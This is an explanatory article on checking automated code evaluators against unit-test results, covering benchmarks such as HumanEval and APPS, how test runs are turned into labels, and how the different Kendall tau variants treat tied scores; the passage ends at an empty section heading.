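# Checking automated code evaluators against unit tests: Kendall and Spearman correlations and their limits

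## Why code evaluators are checked against test results

An automated code evaluator scores a computer program without running tests on it. Researchers build these evaluators mainly to judge programs that language models write. Some compare the program's text with a known solution, and others use a second language model to judge whether the program works. Either kind can be wrong, so an evaluator's developers have to show that its scores measure something real about the programs. They commonly do this by running existing tests on a set of programs and computing how well the evaluator's scores agree with the pass or fail results. The usual measures of agreement are Kendall's and Spearman's correlation coefficients, which compare orderings and ignore the size of the gaps between scores.

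### Programs, tests and benchmarks

In this literature, a generated program is usually one short function. A researcher gives a language model a description of a programming task, called a problem, and the model writes code to solve it. Because the model's output is partly random, one problem can yield hundreds of different candidate programs.

A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If the problem is to add 1 to every number in a list, a test might supply the list 1, 2, 3 and check that the program returns 2, 3, 4. All the tests for one problem form its test suite. A reference solution is a program, usually written by a person, that is known to solve the problem correctly.

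A benchmark is a collection of such problems. The most important one here is HumanEval. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it together with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each with the function's name and inputs, a description in English, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. The problems vary widely in difficulty. A single attempt by Codex passed the tests with probability 0.9 on the add-1 problem and 0.005 on a problem about unscrambling a string.

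The benchmark's software runs every test in the suite and counts a program as correct only if it passes them all. Because the tests check only the program's behavior, two programs with no lines in common can both pass, and one wrong character can make a program fail. Passing is evidence of correctness but not proof, since a suite covers a small share of the possible inputs.

### Kinds of evaluator

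The oldest approach is to measure token overlap, and the best-known metric of this kind is BLEU, which came from machine translation. BLEU splits the generated program and the reference solution into tokens (names, keywords, symbols), counts how many runs of one to four tokens they share, and lowers the score if the generated program is too short. ROUGE, METEOR and chrF count overlap in other ways. CodeBLEU also compares the two programs' grammatical structure and how values flow through them.

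BLEU can score broken code above working code. In *CodeScore*, Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023) took a standard sorting routine as the reference and changed one symbol in a copy so that it no longer compiled. The broken copy had a BLEU score of 0.961, while a working version with different variable names and an early exit scored 0.204.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare more than the wording of two programs. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) feeds both programs to a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which depends on the surrounding code. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other program and averages the similarities. Two ways of writing a square root can then count as partly similar even if they share only the letter x.

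Dong and colleagues trained an evaluator, CodeScore, on programs whose test results they already had. It estimates a program's pass fraction, the share of a suite's tests that the program passes, and can work from the reference solution, the problem description or both.

A language-model judge needs no special training, only a prompt. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) instructs GPT-3.5 to read the problem and the program and give a score from 0 to 4. *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) has the model analyse the code step by step before answering yes or no. In a variant, the model lists the program's errors by type, and more serious errors lower the score more. Neither evaluator needs a reference solution, though a user can supply one.

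Tong and Zhang used several kinds of evaluators to score the same four programs. The problem was to sort the letters of each word alphabetically while leaving the words in place. One program omits the step that joins the sorted letters back into a word, one does nothing, one is the reference solution with a variable renamed, and one solves the problem in a different way.

| Evaluator | Missing step (fails) | Does nothing (fails) | Renamed variable (passes) | Different route (passes) |
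|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.779 | 0.010 | 0.858 | 0.231 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.852 | 0.052 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| CodeBERTScore (F1 version) | 0.990 | 0.796 | 0.976 | 0.800 |
| ICE-Score, no reference | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CodeJudge, yes/no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

BLEU scores a broken program far above a working one, and CodeBERTScore gives its highest score in the row to a program that fails. ICE-Score ranks the passing programs above the failing ones but gives the near miss and the empty function the same 2.0. Tong and Zhang picked the example to motivate their own method, so it shows the kinds of error but not how common they are.

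The table also shows why rank correlations are appealing, because the evaluators use very different scales. One runs from 0 to 4, one has only two values, and CodeBERTScore gives 0.796 to a function that does nothing. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare all of these evaluators. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that the way an evaluator ranks candidates matters more than the absolute value of its scores.

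### Why anyone wants an evaluator when tests exist

Code evaluators are useful mostly because tests often don't exist, and for some tasks they are hard to write. Tong and Zhang mention programs that collect data from websites, where the tester must first build stand-ins for the outside systems that the program uses. Large test collections tend to come from places where people had already written the tests. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems with more than 130,000 tests. The tests came from programming-competition websites, which had produced them for their own use.

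Running the tests also has drawbacks. Dong and colleagues point out that executing every program on every test takes computing power and requires the software libraries for each task, and that a generated program might delete files or carry malicious code. Testing generated code safely requires something like the sandbox that Chen and colleagues built for HumanEval, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code away from the host machine and blocks most of its network traffic.

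Evaluators can also help in everyday programming, when a programmer has typed half a function and the tool must pick one suggestion to show, with no test suite to check the candidates. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model judges in software engineering, describes an experiment in which a trained judge re-ranked ten candidate programs for each HumanEval problem. Taking the top-ranked candidate raised one code-writing model's success rate from 21.2% to 31.1%.

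Interest in judges has grown fast, but confidence in them has grown less. He and colleagues found one study from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025, counting up to August. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of such judges, sums up earlier work by calling them promising but fragile, because their verdicts come close to human preferences on average but change with the model, task format and prompt wording.

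Code evaluators need to be checked, but researchers can compare them with test results only on problems that have tests, which are the problems where evaluators are least needed. Anyone who then relies on an evaluator for untested tasks is assuming that a good result on the tested problems carries over.

### From human ratings to test results

Before researchers checked code evaluators against tests, they checked them against human judgment. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, studied programs that translate Java code into C#. They spent about 45 hours scoring 2,250 translated functions for correctness by hand. BLEU correlated with these scores at 0.583, and RUBY, their own metric, at 0.775. They called BLEU's correlation weak, although 0.583 is well above zero. Their stronger argument is that BLEU depends on matching runs of tokens and very little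 on the order of those runs, so they could rearrange a translation without changing its BLEU score. If the rearranged pieces open, read and close a file, the program no longer works.

Comparisons with human ratings gave conflicting results on how bad BLEU was. *CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the metric of that name, also used human scores as its standard and found that plain BLEU correlated with them at 0.967, 0.940 and 0.923 on three tasks. The tasks and systems differed from those of Tran and colleagues, but a reader in 2020 could have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the two papers.

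Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to judge generated programs by running them. *SPoC* (2019), on turning line-by-line English descriptions into C++ programs, used public tests to guide the search for a solution and added hidden tests for the final evaluation. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) evaluated its translations both by comparing their text with a reference and by running tests. From C++ to Java, only 3.1% of the translated functions were identical to the reference, but 60.9% returned the right outputs, so exact matching would have rejected most of the correct translations.

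Lachaux and colleagues write that BLEU does not correlate well with the share of working translations, but their evidence is more mixed. The six language pairs in their results fall in the same order on both measures, with Java to C++ at the top (BLEU 97.0, 80.9% working) and Python to Java at the bottom (BLEU 64.6, 24.7% working). The results do show that code with a respectable BLEU score can mostly fail. But because each figure is an average over a whole set of translations, we can't tell from them whether BLEU separates working programs from broken ones within a language pair.

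On APPS, average BLEU scores and test results could disagree about which model was better. GPT-Neo, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, solved 1.12% of the problems, compared with 0.40% for a small version of GPT-2. Yet GPT-Neo had the lower BLEU score on interview-level problems (29.1 against 29.7) and on competition problems (29.3 against 30.2). BLEU also rose as the problems got harder, while the share of solved problems fell. The gaps are small and both models failed nearly every problem, so this is weak evidence about how well BLEU ranks models, but it does not support using BLEU.

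Chen and colleagues came closest to the comparison researchers now make. They used tests to sort individual Codex programs for the same problem into correct and incorrect, then plotted the BLEU scores of each group. The two groups' scores overlap heavily for the four randomly chosen problems they show. Chen and colleagues also argued for trusting tests over text similarity because programmers judge code by testing it, and a team will usually accept new code only after it passes its unit tests.

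A plot of overlapping curves can discredit one evaluator, but ranking ten requires treating test results as the standard and computing a coefficient for each evaluator against them. This was not yet the obvious choice in late 2022. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) compared 23 metrics on code for security testing. They used human evaluation as the reference and wrote that writing unit tests by hand is often unfeasible for large amounts of code.

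In 2023, Zhou and colleagues checked code evaluators against test results. In their acknowledgements, they credit a discussion with Yiwei Qin, who had worked on a trained metric for generated text, for the idea of using functional correctness as a "meta-metric", a measure of the quality of metrics. Another group had already translated HumanEval into 18 more programming languages and published Codex's programs with their test results. Zhou and colleagues used the Python, Java, C++ and JavaScript programs, labelled each program 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and correlated these labels with the scores of nine evaluators. They also compared evaluator scores with human ratings on a different dataset. Dong and colleagues, working at about the same time, also measured evaluators by their correlation with functional correctness, but extended the test suites to an average of more than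 100 tests per problem.

Zhuo quickly adopted the procedure, as did Tong and Zhang. *MATCH* (2025), which presents a newer evaluator, still uses the programs Codex wrote for HumanEval in the same four languages. This reuse lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones, but it also means that much of the evidence about code evaluators comes from one old model's output on 164 introductory problems. Human ratings are still used for qualities that tests don't measure. *DevBench* (2026), for example, checks a judge of relevance and helpfulness against people's scores.

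### Two evaluators and one hundred programs

Suppose a researcher runs tests on 100 generated programs and 20 pass. Two evaluators have scored the same programs without seeing the test results.

Evaluator A gives 100 distinct scores, with no two programs level. Every one of the 20 passing programs scores higher than every one of the 80 failing ones. Evaluator B only answers yes or no, with these results:

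| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| B answers yes | 16 | 4 |
| B answers no | 4 | 76 |

B makes eight mistakes. It accepts four failing programs (false acceptances) and rejects four passing ones (false rejections). A never scores a failing program above a passing one, but it gives no verdict, so its user still has to decide what score is high enough. Which is the better evaluator, and would the same one score higher on both Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients?

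## How test runs become labels

To get the 20 passes and 80 fails in this example, a researcher would sample programs from a language model, extract the code from its replies, run the tests under a time limit, record the outcomes and reduce them to one value per program. The researcher's choices at each step can change a program's label or determine whether the program is in the dataset.

### Sampling the programs

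An evaluator's measured quality depends on which model wrote the programs, because models make different mistakes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, gave language-model judges pairs of programs, one that passed every test and one that failed, and asked which was correct. QwQ, an open-source reasoning model, picked the right program in 88% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in only 61% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two sets of pairs cover partly different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But the judges' ranking also changed. Qwen3-32B was two points ahead of QwQ on Gemini's programs and almost five points behind on Claude's. A check that uses only old Codex programs may therefore be a poor guide to how an evaluator handles a newer model's code.

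Duplicates are another problem, because a model that answers the same prompt many times often repeats itself. If 15 of the 20 passing programs are copies of one solution, an evaluator that recognises this solution gets credit for it 15 times. The mildest remedy is to delete programs with identical text. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) groups programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests, even if their code differs. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) keeps only one program per problem for each fraction of tests passed, which gives an even spread from bad to good that no model would produce by itself.

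### Extracting the code

Models usually surround their code with explanation, so a script has to find the program in the reply. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) takes the longest block that parses as Python and counts a reply with no usable code as an empty program. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) takes the first marked block, or tries the whole reply if that fails. If a reply opens with a two-line usage example and then gives the full function, the first-block rule extracts only the example, and a correct program gets the label "fail". The longest-block rule would extract the function.

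A small fault in the script can ruin a whole dataset. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) had models return their code inside JSON, a data format that writes a line break as a backslash and the letter n. Models sometimes added an extra backslash, and the team report that pass rates drop to near zero unless the script corrects for it. Without that correction, a reader could mistake the formatting error for a collapse in programming ability.

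Some scripts also repair the code. The one in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024) adds standard C libraries that the model left out. This is defensible, since a programmer would fix the omission in seconds, but it can turn a compile error into a pass. If the evaluator reads the original code while the tests run on the repaired version, correctly marking down a missing library can lower the evaluator's measured agreement with the tests.

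Even without repairs, an evaluator's accuracy depends on which text it reads. Jiang and colleagues found that their judges averaged 71.4% accuracy with the model's full reply, 70.3% with the code alone and 69.3% with the comments removed.

### Running the tests

Some generated programs never finish, so every test needs a time limit. Published limits vary widely. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* allows 0.2 seconds per test, with an adjustment for Java, while *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* allows 60 seconds. *PROBE* (2026) sets the limit at three times what the slowest reference solution needs for its longest test. A correct but slow program can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

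Timeouts are probably rare for short functions. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tried limits of a few tenths of a second on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, and fewer than 2% of the problems triggered any timeout.

A test result can depend on the machine as well as the time limit. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026), three runs exceeded a fixed 30-second threshold while the host computer was slow. Other runs within ten minutes of them took more than twice the usual time. Memory can have a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the success rate on one benchmark was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Those tasks involve installing software and working over many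 steps, so a ten-line function should be much less sensitive to such limits.

A test also needs a rule for when two answers count as equal. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test that demands exactly 0.3 will fail a sensible program. Test writers can allow a small tolerance, say one part in a million, but too wide a tolerance lets wrong answers pass. Text output raises the same issue, and *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) normalises it to remove platform differences before comparing.

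### Recording what happened

LeetCode, the programming site that *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) used to run its tests, distinguishes wrong answers, compile errors, crashes, and programs that exceed the time or memory limit. Under an all-tests-pass label, all of these count as fail, so a mistake about why a program failed often does no harm. For example, one grader in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) counted crashes as wrong answers, which doesn't change a pass/fail label. When the researchers re-ran 300 of these supposed wrong answers, 170 were crashes, 128 were real wrong answers, and two were borderline slow runs.

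The reason a program failed starts to matter when researchers leave some failures out. Some studies drop programs that fail every test, or those that fail completely because of errors such as bad syntax, which changes how hard the evaluator's job is. CodeScore, the trained evaluator from Dong and colleagues, has a second output that predicts whether a program will run. Those predictions scored above 90% on measures such as accuracy and precision, even on a benchmark CodeScore had not trained on. A dataset full of programs that don't run would make such an evaluator look good. BLEU would probably do badly on the same dataset if the programs differed from the reference by only a symbol or two, as the broken sorting routine did.

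### One value per program

Suppose a suite has n tests, and write xᵢ = 1 if the program passes test i and 0 if it fails. The two common ways to reduce these results to one value are:

- test label = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ
- pass fraction = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The product is 1 only if the program passes every test. The average gives partial credit, and it can mislead.

A program meant to return the largest number in a list starts with 0 as the largest so far and replaces it whenever it meets a bigger number. It works for any list that contains a positive number, but returns 0 if all the numbers are negative. If one of ten tests uses an all-negative list, the program's pass fraction is 0.9. Adding 90 more tests with all-negative lists lowers the pass fraction to 0.09, because the program now passes 9 tests out of 100. If the 90 new lists all contain positive numbers instead, the pass fraction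 rises to 0.99. The program's test label is fail in all three cases.

The general rule is easy to write down. Sort the tests by the kind of input they use. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the suite, and the program passes a share aₖ of the tests of that kind, then

pass fraction = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The a's describe the program and the w's describe the suite. In the example, the program passes every ordinary test and no all-negative test, so its pass fraction equals the share of ordinary tests, which falls from 0.9 to 0.09. Test writers deliberately look for unusual cases, and automatic test generators produce whatever mix their rules give. The tests are therefore not a random sample of the inputs that real users supply, and the pass fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often the program works in practice.

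Adding tests can change the order of two programs, and a rank correlation uses only that order. Suppose a second program ignores the last number in the list. It fails the five of the original ten tests that put the largest number last, but passes all 90 all-negative tests, where the largest number is never last. Its pass fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.95, while the first program's falls from 0.9 to 0.09. An evaluator that prefers the first program is right under the old suite but wrong under the new one. With pass/fail labels, both programs fail under either suite, so the labels don't rank one above the other.

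The test label also depends on the suite, but in a more limited way. Extra tests can only turn a pass into a fail, and once one test has caught a bug, 90 more that catch the same bug don't change the label. But a single faulty test is enough to fail a correct program.

### The case for partial credit

The main objection to pass/fail labels is that partly correct code is useful. A programmer would much rather start from the program with the negative-number bug than from an empty function, yet both get the same label. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, tested this by having 49 professional programmers rate generated solutions to HumanEval problems. The programmers rated 90 of the 213 failing programs (42%) at least somewhat useful. Passing was still a good sign, since they rated only two of the 77 passing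 programs below that level.

The 42% is probably higher than in an ordinary sample, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems where the program failed but looked a lot like the reference solution. Even so, it shows that pass/fail labels leave out something programmers care about.

The pass fraction may not show how useful a failing program is. The programmers' ratings of usefulness closely followed their estimates of the effort needed to fix the program, with a correlation of 0.94. The largest-number program needs a one-line fix whether its pass fraction is 0.9 or 0.09. Dibia and colleagues used the pass/fail result rather than the pass fraction, and combined it with a measure of how many characters separate the program from the reference. The combination correlated 14% more strongly with usefulness.

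### CodeScore and the enlarged suites

Dong and colleagues chose the pass fraction for CodeScore because they thought it was better than a yes/no value at reflecting differences in how programs behave. They also tried to make it more reliable by adding tests for APPS, HumanEval and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. Their script worked out what type of input each problem takes, generated many inputs of that type, ran the reference solution on them and saved its outputs as the right answers.

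| Dataset | Average tests per problem, before and after | Mean pass fraction, original tests | Mean pass fraction, enlarged suite | Share of programs passing the whole enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS-Eval | 13 → 181 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.001 |
| MBPP-Eval | 3 → 102 | 0.267 | 0.289 | 0.076 |
| HE-Eval (HumanEval) | 8 → 108 | 0.599 | 0.370 | 0.159 |

Running the same programs on enlarged test suites nearly doubled the mean pass fraction on APPS-Eval and cut it by more than a third on HE-Eval. The ranking of the programs also changed. On APPS-Eval, the Spearman correlation between pass fractions on the original and enlarged suites was only 0.41.

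Dong and colleagues argue that with this many tests, better code will tend to pass a higher fraction of them. That is reasonable as a tendency. When they asked ten doctoral students to rate how sensible various scores were for 100 programs, the pass fraction averaged 4.6 out of 5. But extra tests from one generator reduce only the chance variation in which inputs are drawn, and don't change the mix of inputs that the generator tends to produce.

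As the last column shows, only about 37 of the 33,395 test programs in APPS-Eval pass every test, far too few for a useful comparison using pass/fail labels. A correlation on APPS-Eval therefore mostly measures how well an evaluator ranks wrong programs against each other.

Dong and colleagues trained CodeScore to predict the fraction of tests a program passes. They used 267,162 APPS-Eval programs and penalised the squared gap between the predicted and true pass fractions, plus any error about whether the program runs. Given both the task description and a reference solution, CodeScore reached a Spearman correlation of 0.704 with the pass fraction on new APPS-Eval programs. The next best evaluator, CodeBERTScore, reached 0.180. On HE-Eval, which it was not trained on, CodeScore reached 0.660, about twice CodeBLEU's 0.331.

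Dong and colleagues point out that on APPS-Eval, CodeScore agrees with the enlarged suites better than the original tests do (0.704 against 0.41). But CodeScore had an advantage over the original tests because it was trained on output from the same test generator later used to grade it, so this result doesn't show that it measures correctness better than 13 real tests. On the other two datasets, the original tests agreed slightly better with the enlarged suites.

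CodeScore is much faster than running the tests. BLEU took 26 seconds to score the APPS-Eval test programs. Based on the ratios Dong and colleagues give, CodeScore took about 19 minutes, the original tests about 11 hours and the enlarged suites about six days. These times exclude running the tests on all the training programs, so CodeScore saves time overall only if people use it a lot.

### MATCH with both kinds of label

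*MATCH* reports separate experiments with pass/fail labels and with pass fractions. The evaluator turns the task description and the program into two lists of numbers and scores the program by how closely the lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. In the pass/fail version, training pushes the scores of passing programs towards 1 and those of failing programs below a set margin. In the other version, training pushes each program's score towards its pass fraction.

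The pass/fail experiment used the Codex programs for HumanEval, and the pass-fraction experiment used MBPP-Eval, which is all Python. These are the Python results from both:

| Evaluator | Pass/fail: Kendall | Pass/fail: Spearman | Pass fraction: Kendall | Pass fraction: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.132 | 0.188 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.390 | 0.334 | 0.268 | 0.375 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.464 | 0.418 | 0.240 | 0.338 |
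| ICE-Score | 0.341 | 0.310 | 0.275 | 0.330 |
| CodeScore, description only | – | – | 0.341 | 0.488 |
| MATCH | 0.668 | 0.701 | 0.374 | 0.516 |

MATCH comes first in every column, but its Spearman correlation falls from 0.701 with pass/fail labels to 0.516 with pass fractions. ICE-Score's rises slightly, and ROUGE-1 overtakes CodeBERTScore. The labels may not explain these differences, because the problems, the models that wrote the programs, the tests and MATCH's training target also changed. A fair comparison would use both kinds of label on the same programs, which MBPP-Eval allows, since a pass fraction of 1 is a pass.

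MATCH's lead over CodeScore is also less certain than it looks. Dong and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.572 on MBPP-Eval for a description-only version of CodeScore trained first on APPS-Eval, which is higher than MATCH's 0.516. On HumanEval, MATCH was trained on labels from the same benchmark it was tested on, while BLEU and ICE-Score used no labels.

The MATCH team also argue for partial credit, saying that engineers value code with small, fixable errors. Their example is a program that mishandles capital letters when it removes vowels. It fails the tests, but MATCH gives it 0.774, and the team present this score as a strength. In their pass/fail experiment, however, a high score for a failing program lowers the correlation. Pass/fail labels are therefore unsuitable for validating an evaluator meant to reward near misses, because they count near misses as plain failures.

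In the pass/fail results for JavaScript, ICE-Score has a higher Kendall coefficient than MATCH (0.540 against 0.439) but a clearly lower Spearman coefficient (0.437 against 0.630). Both coefficients use the same programs and labels, so the disagreement must come from how the coefficients work or how the team computed them.

### Matched pairs of programs

Researchers can also choose the programs so that exactly half pass. Jiang and colleagues took one passing and one failing program for each problem and discarded problems where every sample passed or every sample failed. Guessing then gives 50% accuracy, and a problem's difficulty doesn't help an evaluator predict which programs pass.

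In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) paired almost identical programs. They took real code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet change one element into something plausible that doesn't exist, such as an invented function or library. They ran both versions and kept a pair only if the original ran cleanly and the altered one produced the expected error. A judge gets credit only if it accepts the original and rejects the altered version, so one that accepts everything scores zero. The best judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, got 92.1% of the 1,951 pairs right. GPT-4o-mini got 52.3%, although it accepted 79% of the originals and rejected 72% of the altered versions.

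These designs give up a realistic mix of programs. Jiang and colleagues exclude problems that a model always or never solves. Erfanian and colleagues leave out logic errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, because these often produce a wrong answer without any error message. They also select pairs that some judges had already gotten wrong, so their percentages describe hard cases.

Matching pairs also removes the natural pass rate, which users need to judge how far to trust an evaluator when it accepts a program. Evaluator B from the earlier example accepts 80% of passing programs and 5% of failing ones. In a dataset of matched pairs, 94% of the programs it accepts would be correct. In the original set of 100, where 20 pass, 80% would be. If only one program in a hundred passed, it would be 14%. The pass rate also affects some correlation coefficients, so results from matched pairs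 are hard to compare with those from ordinary samples.

Tied scores are also a problem when judges are tested on pairs of one correct and one wrong program. When Jiang and colleagues had judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5, instead of comparing the two directly, about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied them in 46.9%. Its accuracy is 86% if we ignore the ties, 69% if each tie counts as half a success, and 45.5% if ties count as failures.

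## Kendall's tau with pass/fail labels

Qwen3-14B's accuracy on matched pairs depended heavily on how much a tie counted. Kendall's coefficient has the same problem across a whole dataset, because it compares every program with every other one. When the labels are only pass or fail, at least about half of those comparisons are ties. Statisticians and translation researchers have handled ties in at least six ways, and most of the resulting coefficients are called "Kendall's tau".

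### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau is based on whether the scores and labels put each pair of programs in the same order. A pair is concordant if the higher-scoring program passes and the other fails, and discordant if the higher-scoring program fails and the other passes. If the two scores or the two labels are equal, the pair is tied. The first step in calculating tau is to subtract the number of discordant pairs from the number of concordant pairs.

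The 100 programs in the running example form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. In 190 of them both programs pass, and in 3,160 both fail. Both programs in each of these 3,350 pairs have the same label, so neither evaluator can order them correctly or incorrectly. That leaves 20 × 80 = 1,600 mixed pairs, each with one passing and one failing program.

Evaluator A scores every passing program above every failing one, so all 1,600 mixed pairs are concordant. Evaluator B accepts 16 of the 20 passing programs and rejects 76 of the 80 failing ones. Pairing each passing program it accepts with each failing program it rejects gives 16 × 76 = 1,216 concordant pairs. Pairing the four passing programs it rejects with the four failing programs it accepts gives 4 × 4 = 16 discordant pairs. In the other 368 mixed pairs, B gives both programs the same answer.

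Some variants of tau also depend on how the evaluator scores two programs with the same label. Evaluator A always gives the two programs different scores, while evaluator B gives both the same answer in 2,982 of the 3,350 same-label pairs.

| Kind of pair | Symbol | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | C | 1,600 | 1,216 |
| Discordant | D | 0 | 16 |
| Different labels, same score | Tₛ | 0 | 368 |
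| Same label, different scores | Tₗ | 3,350 | 368 |
| Same label, same score | Tₛₗ | 0 | 2,982 |
| All pairs | N | 4,950 | 4,950 |

### What the variants have in common

Let n₁ be the number of passing programs and n₀ the number of failing ones. The AUC is the probability that a random passing program scores above a random failing one, with ties counted as half. Choosing one program of each kind at random is the same as choosing one of the n₁n₀ mixed pairs at random, so

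AUC = (C + ½Tₛ) / n₁n₀

Every mixed pair is concordant, discordant or tied by score, which means that n₁n₀ = C + D + Tₛ. Doubling the AUC and subtracting 1 gives

2 × AUC − 1 = (2C + Tₛ − C − D − Tₛ) / n₁n₀ = (C − D) / n₁n₀

and therefore

C − D = n₁n₀ × (2 × AUC − 1)

Somers' D equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. A has an AUC and a Somers' D of 1. B has an AUC of (1,216 + 184) / 1,600 = 0.875 and a Somers' D of 0.75. For a yes/no evaluator like B, Somers' D is also the acceptance rate for passing programs minus the acceptance rate for failing ones, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

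Any coefficient with C − D as its numerator is therefore Somers' D multiplied by a factor, which can be large and depends on the pass rate and the number of ties. SAS, a statistics software company, gives an example with 24 observations, a three-level score and a yes/no outcome. Of the 140 mixed pairs, 69 are concordant, 21 are discordant and 50 are tied. C − D is 48, and dividing it by each coefficient's denominator gives 0.17 for tau-a, 0.31 for tau-b, 0.34 for Somers' D and 0.53 for gamma.

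### The variants

Many of the variants come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a regular contest for automatic evaluators of translations. The organisers compare each evaluator's scores with human ratings, and they have changed their version of Kendall's coefficient several times. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) collected the formulas and proposed a new measure, pairwise accuracy. Tau-10, tau-13 and tau-14 are named after the contests of 2010, 2013 and 2014.

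| Measure | General formula | With pass/fail labels | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (C − D) / N | Somers' D × n₁n₀ / N | 0.323 | 0.242 |
| tau-b | (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₗ)(C + D + Tₛ)] | Somers' D × √[n₁n₀ / (C + D + Tₗ)] | 0.569 | 0.750 |
| tau-c | 2(C − D) / [n²(m − 1)/m] | Somers' D × 4n₁n₀ / n² | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| gamma (= tau-13) | (C − D) / (C + D) | Somers' D × n₁n₀ / (C + D) | 1 | 0.974 |
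| tau-14 | (C − D) / (C + D + Tₛ) | Somers' D | 1 | 0.750 |
| tau-10 | (C − D − Tₛ) / (C + D + Tₛ) | Somers' D − Tₛ / n₁n₀ | 1 | 0.520 |
| Pairwise accuracy | (C + Tₛₗ) / N | not a multiple of Somers' D | 0.323 | 0.848 |

Every row uses the same programs, labels and scores, but A wins under five of these measures and B wins under tau-b and pairwise accuracy.

Tau-a, which Kendall proposed in 1938, divides by the total number of pairs, including those that can't be concordant, so even a perfect evaluator can't reach 1. The maximum in this example is 1,600 / 4,950 = 0.323, which A reaches.

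Tau-b, Kendall's 1945 revision, replaces N with the geometric mean of the number of pairs with different scores and the number of pairs with different labels. These numbers are 4,950 and 1,600 for A, and both are 1,600 for B. A gets a lower tau-b than B because it gives different scores to programs with the same label, which makes the denominator larger. Most people will get tau-b by default, because the *kendalltau* function in SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, computes it unless another version is specified.

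Alan Stuart introduced tau-c in 1953. In its formula, n is the number of programs and m is the number of distinct scores or distinct labels, whichever is smaller. With pass/fail labels, m is 2, provided the evaluator gives at least two different scores, and the formula reduces to 4(C − D) / n². A perfect evaluator gets 1 if half the programs pass and 0.64 if a fifth do. Deutsch and colleagues print the formula without its leading factor of 2, which halves the standard value, giving 0.320 for A and 0.240 for B. SciPy includes the factor. The omission doesn't change which evaluator comes first, but it would make a perfect evaluator on an evenly split dataset look mediocre, with a tau-c of 0.5.

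Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out all tied pairs. The 2013 contest used the same formula, so tau-13 is gamma. Tau-14, which the contest used from 2014 to 2016, leaves out pairs with equal labels but keeps pairs with equal scores in the denominator. With pass/fail labels, that denominator is the number of mixed pairs, and tau-14 is Somers' D.

Tau-10 is the only version of tau in the table that isn't a multiple of Somers' D, because its numerator also subtracts ties between passing and failing programs, counting each as a full mistake. Since C + D + Tₛ = n₁n₀, tau-10 equals 2C / n₁n₀ − 1, which is what Somers' D would be if ties counted as zero in the AUC instead of half.

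Readers can't reliably infer the formula from the name of a tau variant. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann describe the contest's early rule as a form of tau-a that ignores ties in the human ratings and penalises ties in the evaluator's scores. This rule is tau-10, but the formula they print is (C − D) / (C + D), which penalises ties in the evaluator's scores only if those pairs count as discordant. Under the usual definition of "discordant", the formula gives gamma, which is 0.974 for B instead of 0.520.

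### When an evaluator ties a pass with a fail

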